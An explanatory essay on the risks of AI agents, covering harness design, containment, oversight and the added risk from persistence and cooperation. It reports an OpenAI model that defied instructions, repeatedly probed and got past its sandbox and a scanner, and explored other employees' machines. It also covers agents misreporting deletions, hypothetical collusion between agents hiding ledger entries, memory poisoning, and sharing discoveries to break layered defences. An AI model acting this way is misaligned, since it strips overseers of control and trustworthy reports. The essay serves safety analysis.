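# Persistence, cooperation and permission in AI agents: what they demand of containment, oversight and deployment scope

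## What AI agents, containment and oversight are

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model works through a task in repeated steps, using software tools to look things up and change things. The model is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Such a model can answer a question about an invoice by itself, but as part of an agent it can also open the invoice, compare it with the purchase order and write to the supplier. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which edit software on a user's computer, are widely used examples of agents.

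In the 1990s the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings described an intelligent agent as a system that perceives an environment and acts on it in pursuit of goals. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) keep that idea in their survey of the field, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, where an agent observes, keeps track of its task, decides, acts and adjusts to what happens. Earlier agents did narrow jobs, while agents built on language models attempt a far wider range. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguish AI agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users and not directly with, say, a flight-booking site, and from traditional software, which cannot adapt to vague instructions.

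Agents are hard to supervise because they choose their own intermediate steps, so nobody can fully list their permitted actions and likely failures in advance. Tang and Saadé (2026) point out in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* that an observer could mostly do this for older automation, such as trading bots, when the system was designed.

### The agent loop

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to match each of April's supplier invoices to a purchase order and a bank payment, and to list anything that does not match. The agent would follow the sequence that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent.

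1. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the bookkeeper's request.
2. The model receives the prompt and generates text. This is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in the invoice folder.
3. The harness carries out the tool call and adds the result to the prompt.
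4. The model receives the longer prompt and generates again. Having the file list, it now requests the first invoice, then the matching purchase order, then the bank record.

The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, such as a report that 212 invoices match and three need attention. Control then returns to the bookkeeper. A run is one continuous execution of this kind, and its trajectory is the whole sequence of actions and observations.

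The loop has no preset number of steps. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user. Each call lengthens the prompt, and a model can take in only so much text at once, so the Codex harness replaces the history with a condensed version when it passes a set length. The agent's output includes the changes it has made as well as its closing message. A coding agent's main product is often the code it has changed on the user's machine. If the invoice agent can write to the ledger, the ledger has already changed by the time the bookkeeper reads the message.

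### Model and harness

In that sequence, the model only produced text requesting a file, and other software opened the file. Brooker (2026), in a blog post on controlling agents, stresses that running a model has no effect on the outside world until tools are attached. *SkVM* (2026), a paper on reusable instructions for agents, likewise places the harness between the model and the operating environment.

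Engineers shorten this to "agent = model + harness", a formula that Trivedy, writing for the software company LangChain, popularized in early 2026, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of eleven coding agents' source code. Guo and colleagues write it out in full, with M for the model and H for the harness:

A = ⟨M, H⟩ = ⟨M, I_obs, C, L, I_act, S, V⟩

The last six symbols are the parts of the harness. The table shows what each part might do in the invoice task.

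| Part | Side | Work in the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| M, model | Model | Proposes the next action or writes the final answer |
| I_obs, observation interface | Harness | Turns scanned invoices and ledger rows into input for the model |
| C, context manager | Harness | Selects which earlier results stay in the prompt |
| L, control loop | Harness | Calls the model again after each result and ends the run |
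| I_act, action interface | Harness | Carries out ledger lookups, emails or payments |
| S, state and artifact store | Harness | Keeps the list of matched invoices between steps |
| V, verification and governance | Harness | Checks totals and holds payments for approval |

Writers still use the terms "harness", "scaffold" and "agent" loosely. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds recurring features but no single definition, and mentions writers who reserve "scaffold" for whatever developers assemble before the run begins. Bolin's post uses "agent" for the harness alone. The harness's role is clearer. An agent's access, meaning what it is technically able to reach, depends on the harness and the systems the harness connects to. A company can put the same model into one harness that only reads the ledger and another that pays suppliers. According to *The Hitchhiker's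 Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the harness also logs each step and enforces the sandbox, the closed computing environment in which an agent runs. Much of the practical work of containment and oversight therefore happens in the same layer of software, which makes the two easy to confuse.

### Containment, oversight and alignment

Containment means technical limits on what an agent's actions can affect, whatever the agent tries. For example, a harness with no payment tool and no bank password keeps an agent from paying suppliers even if it tries to. An instruction in the prompt not to pay them isn't containment, because it works only if the model follows it. Brooker calls this layer a box and says it should be exact, deterministic and outside the agent. In his view, careful prompting and training raise the success rate but cannot guarantee safety, because people build agents precisely for their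 flexibility.

Codex's harness gives the model a written description of the sandbox and separately enforces that sandbox on the command-line tool that comes with Codex. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere fall outside the sandbox and need their own guardrails. Anyone assessing an agent's containment therefore needs to know which of its tools the sandbox covers, as well as whether it has one.

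Oversight is people's ability, with or without automated help, to notice, understand and stop what an agent does. The automated help is often a monitor, a system that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and raises alerts or halts the run. An agent's own reports are a poor substitute for monitoring. In *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study, agents reported that they had deleted confidential information when the underlying data was still accessible. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) recommends using ordinary code to check such claims against the real state of the system. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* warns that telling an agent to stop does little while it can still use its tools. Stopping an agent reliably may therefore require cutting off its access to them, which is a form of containment.

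Alignment is a model's tendency to act as its makers intend across situations. It is a property of the model, and developers work on it mainly through training, whereas containment is part of the agent's surroundings and oversight is the work of the people in charge, using their instruments. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes work on the separate layers after the company had paused internal use of a long-running model. OpenAI trained the model to keep to its instructions over longer runs, added a monitor that reads whole trajectories and can pause a session, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

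Success in one layer does not ensure success in the others. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* summarizes an essay by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who argue that even a system designed to follow instructions could become hard to control once people can no longer understand its decisions. The term people use for a problem also influences the remedy they choose. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) observe that AI safety researchers have largely read the year's incidents as a crisis for alignment, and seek a middle ground between the AI safety and cybersecurity communities. In September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control broadly enough for both camps, as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, Hindustan Times' *‘Significant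 loss of control’* reports. Directing, constraining and stopping a system correspond roughly to alignment, containment and oversight.

A deployment can also have strong containment without oversight. Suppose the invoice agent works on a copy of the ledger, on a machine with no network connection, and nobody reads its logs. The agent is well contained, but it can still mark invoices as matched when they are not, and the error may surface only when a supplier complains. The sandbox limits the direct damage to one copy of the ledger, but it does not stop people from later making payments based on a wrong list. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* quotes a security executive, Paul Cragg, on agents that take an unintended action and then report that the task went fine. Poor oversight can weaken containment too, because a gap in the sandbox stays open until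 someone looks for it. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, makes the broader claim that people cannot contain what they cannot see.

A case from OpenAI's own testing shows the reverse. The company had told a model to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, which it uses for internal messaging. The model got past the sandbox's limits and posted them to a public contest for training small language models. OpenAI closed the posting quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it. The model leaked only a harmless training technique. Had it leaked customer data or made a bank transfer, an equally fast reaction would not have prevented the harm. By the definition above, an agent that people watch but cannot stop in time is only partly overseen. If an action takes effect at once, better monitoring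 will not help, but requiring approval beforehand or having a way to reverse the action afterwards will. In its advice to public institutions, United Nations University lists interruption and rollback, along with monitoring and logging, as core features of governance.

### Do agents need goals of their own?

Some writers deny that these systems are agents at all. An essay published by Social Europe in September 2026 defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and proposes testing for it by asking whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. The author applies this test to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The author interprets the agents' behaviour as obedience rather than the rebellion others saw, because they kept pursuing assigned tasks, many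 of them impossible as set, that a being with its own goals would have questioned. People also carry out absurd orders, but the author argues that they have to overcome judgement, values or at least discomfort to do so, whereas these systems are very sophisticated instruments with nothing to overcome.

All of this may be true without affecting the engineering definition, which requires only action toward a task. Guo and colleagues say that the goal shapes a particular run but is not an internal component of the agent. Tang and Saadé add that the computing term is not the legal one, under which an agent may bind the person it acts for. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026), a working paper by a computer scientist and a philosopher, describes the agency in current AI systems as a capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents. If the invoice agent pays the wrong supplier,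 the money is lost whether or not the agent had ends of its own. The Social Europe essay does not dispute this, and says such instruments urgently need effective control. Its strongest claim is that responsibility stays with the people who set the goals and the operating conditions.

An agent's assigned goal may explain less of its conduct than the essay suggests. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, holds that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. If so, the goal an agent pursues can differ from the one its user gave it. Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents*, writes that people no longer always have to choose the work an AI system does. Both observations make the assigned task a weak guide to what an agent will do, though neither proves that agents have ends in the philosophical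 sense.

### From useful properties to greater risk

The worry about AI agents can be stated as an argument with four premises. First, buyers pay for agents that keep working (persistence), work together (cooperation) and are allowed to act (permission). Second, each of these properties adds to what people must contain and oversee. Third, containment and oversight do not improve automatically as agents do. Fourth, people can limit the scope in which they use a model without limiting its capabilities. If all four premises hold, developers and their customers should widen an agent's scope only as fast as their containment and oversight allow, however capable the model is.

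The claim about buyers is empirical, and its support is mostly descriptive. *Before It's Too Late*, an essay by Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva for the peace research institute SIPRI, distinguishes agents by all three properties: they interact with digital services and other agents, over extended periods, without human intervention. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), traces a shift from conversational answers to persistent work. These accounts of what the products do and where the technology is heading are not sales figures, and they don't show how much customers would pay for an agent that stopped and asked more often.

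The three properties necessarily enlarge the task of protection. A longer run contains more actions to review, a second agent adds a channel between the two, and a payment tool adds payments that can go wrong. How much the danger rises in practice is an empirical question. OpenAI reports that persistence gave its long-running model more opportunities for unwanted actions, and Glinska (2026), in *AI Agents Are Learning to Skirt the Rules*, writes that the autonomy that makes an agent useful also makes it hard to predict, monitor and control. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* likewise describes some of the traits that could let agents escape human ownership as ones that make models economically useful.

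Whether protection keeps up is a purely empirical question, and people disagree about it. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, from August 2025, argues that people have always delegated work to others whose interests differ from their own, and that the familiar techniques of supervision will mostly carry over to agents. Yet the writer found Claude Code's requests for permission so tiresome, and often so hard to understand, that he began to give blanket approval for many common commands. That is one user's experience, but it shows a safeguard weakening through ordinary use. OpenAI's experience is stronger evidence, since its existing evaluations missed the failures that its long-running model then produced. These cases don't refute the essay's optimism about what supervision can achieve, but they suggest that someone has to keep rebuilding the supervision,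 and the writer himself expects a period of trial and error.

The premise about scope is partly a point about design. Deployment scope includes a model's users, tools, data and approvals, which a company can change without changing the model. Chan and colleagues conclude that restricting an agent's interactions restricts the harm it can do. The premise is also an empirical bet that the restrictions will hold as the model becomes more capable. Altman and Brockman seem unwilling to rely on that alone, since they propose limits on how far the intelligence of future systems may exceed that of humans. OpenAI's contest posting is a small piece of evidence for their view, because the model was capable enough to get past the company's limit on where it could post.

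## Persistence: agents that keep working and keep trying

Persistence means that an agent continues over time. How much this adds to the work of containment and oversight depends on what continues. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, distinguishes persistence of conversation, task, memory, skill, environment and authority. Another kind is persistence of effort, where an agent tries again after a failure. The table shows each kind in the work of the invoice agent.

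| Kind | What continues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Earlier messages | The bookkeeper writes "now do May", and the April request is still in the prompt |
| Task | Unfinished work | The bank's site goes down on Friday, and the agent resumes on Monday at invoice 140 |
| Memory | Records of past events | In June the agent has a note that one supplier always bills in two parts |
| Skill | Procedures that worked | The agent saves a script for reading one supplier's invoices and runs it every month |
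| Environment | Changes to the outside world | An entry stays in the ledger after the run has ended |
| Authority | Permission to act | The agent can still log in to the bank after the April job is finished |
| Effort | Attempts after a failure | The ledger rejects an entry, and the agent tries again in another form |

An agent can have some of these without the rest. In Generative Agents, an experiment that Zhu and Cai describe, twenty-five agents remembered past events and planned their days, but they acted only inside a simulated town. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, saved programs that had worked and reused them. None of these agents had lasting authority over real systems. If an agent can no longer open a company's ledger, it can do little with its memory of April's invoices. But one that keeps its bank login can go on paying suppliers after the company's rules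 have changed.

### What persistence is worth

Some work is only possible for an agent that keeps going. OpenAI designed an internal model to work alone for very long periods, and in 2026 that model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim in geometry about how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Many approaches fail in this kind of research, so an agent that returned to its user at the first obstacle would contribute little. In more everyday use, agents that keep information between tasks avoid repeating work and can adapt to a user or codebase without retraining, as the survey *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) points out.

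The best-known measure of how long a task agents can finish comes from METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and run each model on the same tasks. They then fit a curve in which a model's odds of success fall as the human time t rises:

log(odds of success) = a − b log t

The odds are even when log t = a/b, and that value of t is the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of five hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people five hours.

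The horizons have grown quickly. In the January 2026 table, the horizon was about 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In May, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR calls measurements beyond 16 hours with those tasks unreliable.

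The growth rate depends partly on the choice of tasks. With its revised set, METR found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old set. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although none of these models had changed.

In November 2026 METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models remained weaker on tasks where success depends on judgement. When the testers asked models to design new evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

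A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the agent runs. An agent might complete a five-hour human task in twenty minutes, or spend two days failing at a task that a person finishes in a morning. Zhu and Cai add that the horizon does not measure how long anyone can safely leave an agent unattended, since a 50% success rate is too low for many uses and the test tasks are comparatively tidy.

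The same multiple on the scale can also represent different increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

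Naam makes a stronger criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing charts such as METR's with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that real work is messier and that agents reliably complete much shorter pieces of it. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that agents could complete with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The comparison includes little data from Anthropic, which has not published equally detailed figures.

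If Naam is right, persistence is worth less to buyers today than the charts suggest, but that would not make it proportionally less dangerous. An agent that cannot finish a task may still work on it for hours and change files, send messages or spend money along the way.

### Rare failures over many steps

Length creates risk even if an agent never gets worse as it works. Suppose that at each step the agent has a small probability p of taking a harmful action, and that the steps are independent. The chance of getting through one step safely is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n steps safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one harmful action is therefore:

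P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001, or one step in a thousand, the chance is about 2% over 20 steps and about 86% over 2,000 steps. To keep the risk over 2,000 steps to 5%, the developer would have to reduce p to about one in 39,000.

By the same arithmetic, short tests can miss a common problem. A developer who runs 50 tests of 20 steps each observes 1,000 steps. If p is 0.001, there is a 37% chance that the developer sees no harmful action, but most 2,000-step runs will contain at least one. No number of short tests will reveal behaviour that begins only after an agent has been working for a long time.

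Real steps are rarely independent, and assuming that they are can overstate or understate the risk, depending on how they are linked. Failures may cluster in a few bad runs. If one step in ten is harmful on average in 1% of runs, and the other runs are safe, the average rate is still one harmful step in a thousand. But the chance that a 2,000-step run contains a harmful action is only about 1%, compared with 86% if the steps were independent. Each bad run would contain about 200 harmful actions, so ending it early would help far more than slightly improving the average step.

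There is evidence that errors cluster in this way. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption that observations don't support. It cites Vending-Bench, a test in which agents manage a simulated vending-machine business over runs of more than 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of mistakes, and it rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear link to the prompt filling up, so room for a longer prompt might not have prevented them.

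The survey also cites work on coding agents in which measurable signs of strain appeared in a trajectory before it failed. This is encouraging for oversight, since a monitor could check for those signs. But the survey found no general theory that predicts which runs will fail.

Repeated success is hard because every attempt is another chance to fail. If an agent completes a task with probability q, and its attempts are independent, it succeeds k times in a row with probability qᵏ. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would complete ten monthly reconciliations in a row only about 35% of the time. Zhu and Cai cite τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for shops and airlines, in which agents succeeded on every one of several attempts much less often than on a single attempt. A convincing demonstration is therefore weak evidence that an agent will do the job every month.

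### Learning from refusals

Attempts are also linked when an agent learns from each failure. The agent loop makes this easy because the harness adds the result of every action, including error messages, to the prompt. If the ledger rejects an entry because it lacks a purchase-order number, the agent can look up the number and try again. This is one of the most useful things agents do. Zhu and Cai describe an early technique, Reflexion, in which an agent keeps written feedback on its failures and uses it to improve later attempts without changing the model itself.

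An agent can also get information from a security barrier's refusals. If each refusal helps the agent choose a better next attempt, the constant p in the formula understates the risk. For example, if the first attempt at a forbidden action has a 0.1% chance of success and each refusal raises the next attempt's chance by 0.1 percentage points, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 19% after 20 attempts and 73% after 50. If the agent learned nothing, those figures would be about 2% and 5%.

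However, persistence does not help an agent when success is impossible. An agent with no connection to the bank cannot make a payment, no matter how many times it tries. Repeated attempts matter when a barrier has a weakness the agent has not yet found, and designers can rarely be sure that their barriers have none.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's July 2026 account describes this happening during internal use of the model that disproved the Erdős conjecture. In the contest posting described above, the contest's rules required entrants to submit their results publicly, and the model followed those rules instead of OpenAI's order. When the sandbox blocked it, the model kept trying for about an hour before it found a weakness. Earlier models had hit the same obstacle, found no way past it and given up on that part of the task.

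In another run, the model tried to recover solutions that other systems had submitted privately. A scanner blocked its first attempt. The model then got around the scanner, openly telling the user in its comments that this was its aim. OpenAI observes that each step could look acceptable by itself even though nobody would have approved the result, so its new monitor reads whole trajectories.

During the pause that followed, OpenAI turned these incidents into new tests. It also replayed a few of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model explored other running machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it ran a command that would have ended every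 process it had permission to end, but the command timed out.

OpenAI then restored limited internal access. Several weeks later, it reported that it had since seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The safeguards had at first interrupted the model too often, and the company was still adjusting them.

This is the company's own account, and it contains few rates. OpenAI does not give the number of runs, the share that contained an unwanted action or the proportion that the new safeguards caught. Without the number of runs, the quiet weeks after the return are hard to interpret. For example, 300 independent runs with no serious failure would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 1% per run, at the 95% confidence level. OpenAI acknowledges that the replays are limited too. The model's behaviour is partly random and the reconstructed situations were imperfect, so it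 did not necessarily attempt the same action again.

The comparison with earlier models also leaves the cause uncertain. The new model tried for longer, but it may also have been better at finding weaknesses. OpenAI attributes the difference largely to persistence. Testing this would require giving the new model only one attempt, or making an older model continue past the point where it would normally stop. Under either explanation, the practical result for someone running the sandbox is that a barrier adequate for one generation of models was inadequate for the next, and the company learned this from an incident.

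### Instructions lost over long runs

A long-running agent can also lose the rules it started with. One cause is compaction, in which the harness condenses a long history. Even a good summary may omit a prohibition because the prohibition has no bearing on the work that remains. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) lists forgetting explicit orders, such as never to modify a live system, among the typical failures of long tasks.

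In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured the effect with nine tasks and seven models. In one task, the agent is told not to email anyone outside the company and then does a long stretch of ordinary work. The harness compacts the history into a summary, and a user asks the agent to email an outside address. No model broke a rule that was still in the prompt. After a single compaction, the models broke their rules in 30% of cases. The rate was 59% for two models and zero for another, GLM-5.1.

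The agents never broke the rule when the summary preserved it, but broke it 38% of the time when the summary dropped it. GLM-5.1's good record reflected its skill at writing summaries. On a subset of the tasks, it broke rules in 7% of cases when working from its own summaries and in 53% when working from a DeepSeek model's. A company could therefore choose a model for its good behaviour and lose the benefit by letting a cheaper model write the summaries.

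Chen set the harness to shorten the history aggressively, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary products. In a separate comparison, violations rose from 7% to 28% as the word limit for the summary fell from 300 to 15. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not deleting a live database. Models have learned many of the general norms in training, but they can know a company's spending limit only if somebody tells them.

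Chen's harness fixed this part of the problem by reinserting the rule after every compaction. Violations returned to zero, and the reinsertion added about 47 tokens. Rules also survived if they were in the system message, the standing instructions that many harnesses do not compact. A rule that a user gives halfway through a conversation lacks this protection unless the harness can recognise it as a rule.

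In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined which conditions must combine for a lost rule to cause harm. Their 1,800 simulated runs covered five models and sixteen kinds of ordinary work, such as sorting a mailbox or moving a dataset. They varied whether the agent was under pressure to finish, whether its limits were missing from the prompt and whether a forbidden action was technically possible. The agent always had a permitted way to complete the task.

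Agents overstepped in 55% of runs in the main experiment, and in 62% across ten other kinds of work, when the limits were missing and a forbidden action was possible. When the experimenters restored the limits, the rate fell to zero, even though the forbidden action was still possible. The rate was also zero when summaries included the limits, but 87% when they omitted them, so summarizing was not itself the problem.

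Ying and colleagues removed the limits on purpose, so their results show what happens when a rule is missing, not how often rules go missing. An agent without a rule is not disobeying anybody, which makes the problem harder to notice because the agent has no reason to hide what it does or to ask for permission. The experiment also shows why containment is useful, since a forgotten rule does no damage if the harness cannot carry out the forbidden action.

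Agents can lose context by accident on a large scale. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks at a computer's command line, describes one training campaign in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed because of mismatched settings. The harness fell back on a short fragment of the history, and agents repeated work they had already finished. The average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. The data looked ordinary throughout, and an observer who saw only the longer runs might have thought the agents were being more diligent.

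An agent can stop following a rule that is still in its prompt. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 trials with twelve models in a simulated investigation of a server fault. Each model had three rules about what to include in every response and five about what to avoid. In the trials with many extra tool descriptions, Mistral Large 3 included the required incident number every time, but its compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16.

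Gamage found this gap between prohibitions and requirements in three of the four models with detailed results, while Gemma 4 31B was almost unaffected. The amount of text in the prompt predicted failure better than the number of turns did. Chen saw no violations in an uncompressed prompt, but the two studies used different models and prompt lengths. Chen's prompt had only 5,900 tokens, while Gamage's trials reached about 35,000.

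The rules in Gamage's trials concerned formatting, which a program can check exactly, and a ban on revealing passwords may not weaken at the same rate. The pattern is still a problem for oversight. If a company asks its agent to end every message with a line confirming that it has followed policy, the agent could keep producing that line long after it has stopped following the policy.

### Errors and planted text in memory

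The problems described so far arise within a run, so stopping the run limits them, but lasting memory removes that limit. Ding and colleagues explain that an agent is fairly easy to reason about if it forgets everything after each task, because its past is irrelevant as long as its present instructions are sound and its present actions are authorised. Once an agent keeps records, a mistake from one task can affect another months later.

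Some of these mistakes can happen without an attacker. Suppose the invoice agent misreads a document in April and records that a supplier charges no tax. In May it retrieves the note, trusts it over the new invoice and enters the wrong amount. In June that entry seems to confirm the note. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that a minor error early in a single trajectory can lead to serious actions later, and memory extends this process across runs. Summaries of old records also cause mistakes because, according to Ding and colleagues, they can lose the exact date or identifier that a later action needs and still perform well in tests of general recall.

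In memory poisoning, an outsider deliberately places text where an agent will read it, such as in a supplier's document, and the agent stores the text as a fact or an instruction. A false note about a supplier's new bank account might have no effect until the next payment is due. By then the document is no longer in the prompt and the outsider is no longer involved, so a filter that inspects only the current request will find nothing wrong. Chen found a related weakness in compaction, where planted text could cause a summary to leave out a legitimate rule.

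Restarting the agent does not help in either case, because the new run reads the same memory. Someone has to find the bad record and everything the agent derived from it, including other notes and entries in outside systems. That requires a history of where each record came from. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on the subject and found that research had focused more on storing and retrieving information than on governing, repairing or deleting it. They describe rollback, the ability to undo a bad record and its consequences, as the rarest capability.

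### Can training make length harmless?

One objection is that all of this describes badly trained models, and that a longer run by a model that reliably followed its instructions would just contain more good work. This is partly right, because the risk depends on p as well as n. A model with p = 0.00001 has the same 2% risk over 2,000 steps as a model with p = 0.001 has over 20, so a hundredfold improvement in reliability would offset a hundredfold increase in length.

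OpenAI's experience also suggests that forgetting over long runs is at least partly a fault that developers can correct. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and when it trained for this ability, the model stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement. The resistance of Gemma 4 31B in Gamage's trials and the small effect of compaction on general safety norms in Chen's trials support the same conclusion.

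However, training has to keep lowering the failure rate per step as runs get longer. If customers respond to the more reliable model by giving it 20,000 steps instead of 2,000, the risk of a failure during the run rises from 2% to about 18%. Developers also have to show that the rate is lower, which takes far more testing when failures are rare and runs are long.

Better recall also can't recover information that the harness has deleted. In the experiments by Ying and colleagues, the same models overstepped or behaved perfectly depending on whether the prompt included their limits. Training could make a model more cautious when it has no clear authority, and teach it to ask before it deletes or publishes anything. That would help, but the agent would also stop more often, and buyers of long-running agents want it to stop less. A false record in memory poses a similar difficulty, since a model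 that carefully follows it may pay the wrong account.

OpenAI relied on the new monitor and kept access limited in addition to training, so it did not treat training as sufficient. On the available evidence, training can make a run of a given length safer, but how long an agent can safely run still depends on what the harness preserves and what the agent can reach.

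## Cooperation: agents that work together

Agents cooperate when they share information or divide work, which they can do without sending each other messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) treats agents as one system whenever one of them can affect what another does or knows, even if only through a shared folder. The report, which Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, covers failures that arise, spread or grow when agents interact.

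### Three kinds of cooperation

In designed cooperation, people decide how the agents divide the work. A company might have one agent read invoices, another match them to purchase orders and another draft the payments. In self-started cooperation, agents begin to share or divide work without being told to. Collusion is cooperation against the interests of the people the agents serve.

Suppose a company has one agent for supplier invoices and another for staff expenses, and both can write to the same folder. The invoice agent notices that the bank's files put the month before the day and saves a note about this. The expenses agent reads the note and avoids misdating forty claims. Nobody asked for the note, so this is self-started cooperation, but it isn't collusion because it serves the company.

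Now suppose one agent writes in the note that the bookkeeper never opens entries below €50, and both agents start to hide amounts they can't explain in entries of that size. That is collusion, although the agents have again done nothing more unusual than write and read a file. A monitor that flags every unexpected note would also stop the useful one, while a monitor that ignores notes would miss both. Someone has to understand what each note is for to tell the useful one from the collusive one.

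Whether agents are colluding depends on whom each of them serves and what that person wanted, as well as on what the agents tell each other. If the company had run two agents separately to compare their answers, even the harmless note about dates would spoil the comparison. And if one agent works for a buyer and the other for a supplier, the buyer's agent may betray the buyer by sending a note that helps the supplier.

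Economists use the word "collusion" differently. If two shops' pricing agents keep prices high, both shops may benefit, but customers and competition authorities would still call it collusion. Reid and colleagues list this among the failures of shared marketplaces. They note that agents can be linked through the market without exchanging messages, so looking only for secret messages would miss this kind of collusion.

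### What cooperation is worth

The clearest recent example of designed cooperation is the port of Bun, a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the port took 11 days and about 50 workflows, each coordinating multiple agents. In the main stage, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, four groups of 16 Claude agents worked in parallel and rewrote 535,496 lines of code in about two days. Two critical reviews preceded every change. The result did not compile at first, and Claude needed about 12 more hours to fix some 1,600 compiler errors.

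Sixty-four agents working for two days make 128 agent-days, or about 4,200 lines per agent per day. At that pace, one agent would have needed roughly four months. Using many agents saved calendar time but not computing, since translating the code would take about the same amount of computing either way, and reviews and coordination add more. Doubling the number of agents in the main translation would have saved at most one more day, because that stage took only about two of the eleven days.

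The port seems to work. Willison (2026), a software developer, searched his own copy of Claude Code for traces of the new version, found the names of 563 Rust files, and concluded that the port was already running on millions of devices. But this is one project, not a controlled comparison between many agents and one. It was described by a developer whose company Anthropic had bought and who used an unreleased Anthropic model. The job was also unusually easy to divide. The old program specified what the new one should do, and the compiler could report many mistakes.

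Other work is harder to split up. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which about a third of the failures in multi-agent systems came from poor coordination, such as one agent withholding information or another not asking for clarification. The companies they consulted in insurance, finance and online retail rarely connected agents on purpose as of mid-2026, except in coding tools where a lead agent hands out parts of a task. This weakens the claim that buyers already pay for cooperation, at least outside software. Companies may still get cooperation they did not buy, because agents that work for different employees use the same calendars, documents and code.

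### One agent's discovery becomes everyone's

Cooperation also changes how likely a group is to find a weakness in its surroundings. If each agent searches independently and has a 0.5% chance of finding one, the chance that at least one of N agents succeeds is 1 − 0.995ᴺ, the same formula as for repeated attempts.

| Number of agents | Chance that at least one finds the weakness | Average number of finders |
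|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.05 |
| 100 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 1,200 | 99.8% | 6 |

With 1,200 agents, it is almost certain that at least one will discover the weakness, even if they never communicate. In that case, only about six agents would know of it. If those agents share what they found, all 1,200 can use it.

Sharing matters far more when a barrier has several layers. Suppose getting through takes three separate discoveries, and an agent has a 0.5% chance of making each one. A lone agent has about a one in eight million chance of making all three. Among 1,200 agents that don't communicate, the chance that at least one of them makes all three is about 0.015%. If the agents share their discoveries, each one can come from a different agent, and the chance rises to about 99.3%. Layered defences work partly because few attackers can pass every layer, and sharing removes much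 of that advantage.

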